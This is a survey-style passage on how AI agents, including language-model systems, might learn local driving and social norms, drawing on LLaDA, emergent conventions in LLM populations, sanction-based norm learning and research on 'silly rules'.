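LLaDA, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation*, introduced, uses a driver handbook in this way. Its developers argue that translating a whole traffic code into formal logic takes too much work, because of the number of rules and exceptions. LLaDA reads the handbook in ordinary language instead, and needs no training:

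1. It receives a plan ("turn right"), the location, a description of the scene and a note of anything unexpected ("someone honks at me").
2. GPT-4 picks one or two keywords, and a program finds the handbook paragraphs that contain them.
3. GPT-4 rewrites the plan to fit those paragraphs.

In one example, a driver from California wants to turn right at a red light in New York City, and cross traffic honks. LLaDA finds the local rule, which prohibits right turns on red unless a sign permits them, and changes the plan to waiting.

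Twenty-four people who were shown the relevant law judged LLaDA's advice in eight cases. In about 70% of their answers, they said the advice strictly followed the law, and in 83% they called it very or extremely helpful. The advice can still miss part of a rule. For an emergency vehicle approaching from behind on a German motorway, LLaDA's advice was to move right. In slow or stationary traffic, German law requires drivers in the leftmost lane to move left to open a corridor between them and the other lanes.

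The researchers also tested LLaDA with a motion planner trained on recordings from Singapore and then used in Boston, where people drive on the other side of the road. With LLaDA's advice, the planner's average distance from the human driver's path fell from 0.63 to 0.62 metres, and its collision rate fell from 0.58% to 0.56%. These gains are tiny, but the planner was already close to the human path without the advice, so a test that covers only three seconds of driving probably depends very little on knowing local rules.

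Li and colleagues report that the system was too slow to control a car directly and depended on accurate descriptions of the scene. Faster models could reduce the delay, but they wouldn't help with norms that the handbook leaves out.

### When language models form their own conventions

Language models can also develop conventions that they didn't get from any text. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly paired models at random within a group of 24 copies. In each pairing, both copies chose one of ten letters. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The copies could see their last five interactions, but their instructions didn't mention the group.

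For all four models tested, groups settled on a single letter, most within about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 did too. The result resembles self-play on the two-car road, except that the models learned from the history in their instructions, without further training.

Groups chose some letters more often than chance would predict. When the list contained the whole alphabet, they consistently settled on A, which individual models already preferred. Groups could also favour a letter that their members didn't. Asked to choose between Q and M with no history, Llama 3.1 picked M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. By the third interaction, the figure was 56.3%. After two failed matches, a model that had played M and then Q returned to M 85% of the time, while one that had played Q and then M returned to Q only 45% of the time. Small asymmetries like this one built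 up until most groups agreed on M.

The researchers then added agents that always used the other letter, to see how many it took to overturn an established convention. The number ranged from 2% to 67% of the group, depending on the model and the letter. In experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%.

A designer who tested one such agent alone could therefore miss a preference that appears only when many interact. Cars that negotiate with each other through language models might settle on a habit that no local driver shares. The experiment doesn't show that the models would abandon a convention they already knew people followed, because the groups contained no people and the letters had no established meaning. The models also date from 2023 and 2024.

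### Learning from public sanctions

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, designed agents that learn what their group disapproves of by watching who punishes whom. Every agent can see every punishment. Each one trains a classifier, a network that looks at a scene and predicts the probability *p* that the group would punish the agent in it. An agent also gets an extra reward for punishing in line with the group:

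- +α if it punishes when *p* is at least 0.5
- −β if it punishes when *p* is below 0.5
- 0 if it doesn't punish

In the main experiments, β was twice α, so punishing against the group's view cost more than punishing with it earned.

In one of two test games, agents share a field of red, green and blue berries. They can replant any patch, and a colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so the group does best if it agrees on one colour. Half of the agents get double the reward for red berries and the other half for green. Planting takes time that an agent could spend eating. Agents punish each other with a beam that freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second hit soon afterwards takes 10 points from the target.

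Over 20 training runs, groups with the classifier agreed on a colour more often than groups without it and earned more in total. In the second game, where agents have to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up, the classifier again raised the group's earnings. But some groups in the first game settled on blue, which no agent preferred. If agents happened to plant blue early and punished those who didn't help, the classifier learned to label planting blue as approved, and the habit became stable.

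An agent in these games takes on the colour it last planted and usually turns grey after eating, so others can see what it has done. On the road, nothing about a driver's appearance shows that they cut in a minute ago. The researchers suggest using short videos of what happened before each punishment. They also had to stop training the classifier partway through, because the early gains faded if training continued. They suspect that once a behaviour had disappeared, the classifier stopped recognising it as something the group disapproved of.

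### Which norm does a honk refer to?

Vinitsky and colleagues use the car horn to explain their idea. In their example, honking at a driver within earshot counts as disapproval, and staying silent counts as approval. They imagine cars that upload sound and video to a shared database, so that an agent could learn the customs of a new city from honks at other cars. In their second game, agents that learned only from punishments they had observed themselves did better than agents with no classifier, but not as well as agents that could see every punishment.

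Silence is a much weaker signal than a honk. Suppose drivers honk at 20% of violations and at 2% of acceptable manoeuvres, for instance to warn of danger. A honk then multiplies the odds that the manoeuvre broke a norm by 10. A silence multiplies them by 0.8/0.98, or about 0.82, so it takes about 11 silences to cancel one honk. An accurate classifier would give each violation a 0.2 probability of drawing a honk. This is below the cut-off of 0.5, so the classifier would treat every violation as approved. On real roads, the cut-off would have to be lower.

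The car also has to work out why someone honked. If it is driving slowly in the left lane with a long gap in front, the honking driver may object to its speed, its lane or the gap. The car could change one of the three and see whether the honking stops, but each test may annoy or endanger someone. With eight equally likely explanations, the car would need at least three such tests to identify the right one, even if honks were perfectly reliable, because each test gives at most 1 bit of information.

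LLaDA uses the handbook to narrow down the possible explanations for a honk, which works if the handbook contains the right one. The same honk can require opposite corrections in different places. In California, a driver behind may honk at a car that waits at a red light when it could legally turn right. In New York City, cross traffic may honk at a car that does turn.

A fine is clearer than an unexplained sanction because the ticket names the offence. It combines a sanction with text, but it enforces only written law and arrives long after the event. People also seem to respond better when they know what a punishment is for. *Punish and Voice* found that, in a game about contributing to a shared fund, punishment increased cooperation when it came with a signal of the norm.

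#### A test with unexplained sanctions

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can work out a norm when nobody explains the sanction. A small model joined two others to answer difficult exam questions. The other two shared their reasoning with it only if its message followed a hidden norm, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". Otherwise they replied "No response."

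Newcomers that could only look back at the last ten discussions rarely followed the norm, even when they ran on the larger Claude Sonnet. They did better with an added component that analyzed the others' messages and edited the newcomer's own to match, but results varied widely between norms.

The researchers then gave the established members personal habits that nobody enforced. The newcomers copied these too, in many cases more often than the real norm. When the only rule was to include a certain symbol, one component's inferred rules also required a second symbol and two particular words in every message. A car making the same mistake would learn to let others merge, but also to drift towards the kerb because some local taxi drivers do.

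Children also copy pointless actions, but they do so less when copying has drawbacks. To test whether the models would do the same, Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and gave the other members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. The newcomers' accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply, which suggests that they kept copying. If the test included norms that require long messages, the word limit alone may have caused part of the drop. All of these norms concerned the form of a text, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about how an agent would interpret honks.

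### Why pointless rules may be useful

An agent that learns from sanctions will also learn rules that serve no direct purpose. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call these silly rules. A rule is important if following it directly benefits somebody else, and silly otherwise, however much people care about it. Keeping right is arbitrary but not silly, because a driver who breaks the rule endangers others. Raising a hand to thank someone who has let you merge is closer to a silly rule.

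Their main example is the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil, whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. On nine trips in one season, the men carried 402 arrows and used nine. They smoke the feathers over a fire and use only dark ones, although neither practice seems to make an arrow work better. Others mock the one man who uses bright feathers. An AI system that learned only the useful steps would make good arrows but break the group's rules.

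#### More chances to see who enforces the rules

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that silly rules help people judge whether their group still enforces the important ones. In their model, members of a group meet in pairs, as a potential victim and a bystander. An outsider follows the rule only if the bystander is someone who punishes violations. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 point if the outsider complies and loses 1 otherwise. Whether the outsider follows a silly rule doesn't affect the victim, but it still shows whether the bystander punishes violations. If θ is the share of punishers, the victim gains 2θ − 1 points on average under an important rule, so staying in the group is worthwhile only if θ is above one half.

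Members have to estimate θ, the proportion of punishers in the group. Suppose a member's initial guess is equivalent to having seen 1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers, which puts θ at 1.2/2 = 0.6. If the first bystander doesn't punish, the estimate falls to 1.2/3 = 0.4, and the member may leave a group that is worth staying in. When nine out of ten meetings concern silly rules, the member sees nine more bystanders, on average, before the next important meeting. These extra meetings do members almost no harm if showing that they are punishers takes little effort.

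The researchers simulated 1,000 groups of 100 members, with θ set to 0.6 and members uncertain of its value. When 90% of meetings concerned silly rules, about three-quarters of groups survived for 250 rounds, with 50 members on average. Groups with few silly rules lost most of their members before they stabilised. When θ was 0.4, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was better for their members. If members were already confident about θ, silly rules only made them worse off.

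#### Practice in enforcing rules

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, found a second possible benefit. Eight agents at a time gather berries worth 4 points each. One kind is poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent eats it, the berries that agent eats are worth only 1 point each. By then the agent has eaten many other berries, so it is hard to learn which one caused the drop.

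The researchers compared three conditions: no taboo, a taboo on the poisonous berry, and a taboo on both the poisonous berry and a harmless one. When an agent breaks a taboo, the other agents see it change colour. A punished agent loses 35 points. The punisher normally loses 20 points, but gains 15 if the target has broken a taboo.

Without rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. With one taboo, they learned to avoid it because the punishment came soon after the mistake. With an extra, pointless taboo, they learned faster, and for part of the training the group earned more in total, even after subtracting the reward lost through punishment. The difference was clearest in the fourth and fifth of ten stretches of training. The experiment used 15 separate populations for each set of taboos.

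The explanation is that agents had more violations to practise punishing. Chasing and hitting an offender works the same way whatever the offence, so the skill carries over from one rule to another. Compliance doesn't carry over, because an agent has to learn to recognise each forbidden berry separately. When the researchers placed single agents in an empty room with an offender, those trained with the silly rule were quicker to punish.

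The result depends on conditions that favoured it. Agents received a reward for punishing, and a change of colour identified every offender. A driver who honks at someone gets no such reward and may have misjudged what happened.

#### What this means for driving agents

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe two mistakes that an AI system could make if it treated all enforced rules alike. It might expect important rules to vary between places as much as silly ones do. A self-driving car used in a new country should expect gestures of thanks to change, but not the rule against forcing pedestrians to jump out of the way. The system might also break an important rule as readily as a silly one when it can't follow both. It should brake hard for a child even if that seems rude to the driver behind.

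They also ask whether many self-driving cars that ignore silly rules would weaken the enforcement of important ones, but don't answer the question. Suppose drivers in one town object when someone they let in doesn't raise a hand in thanks. A driverless car can't raise a hand, and it won't object when others don't. If such cars became common, people would see fewer objections, and so have less evidence of whether other drivers would object to someone who blocks a junction.
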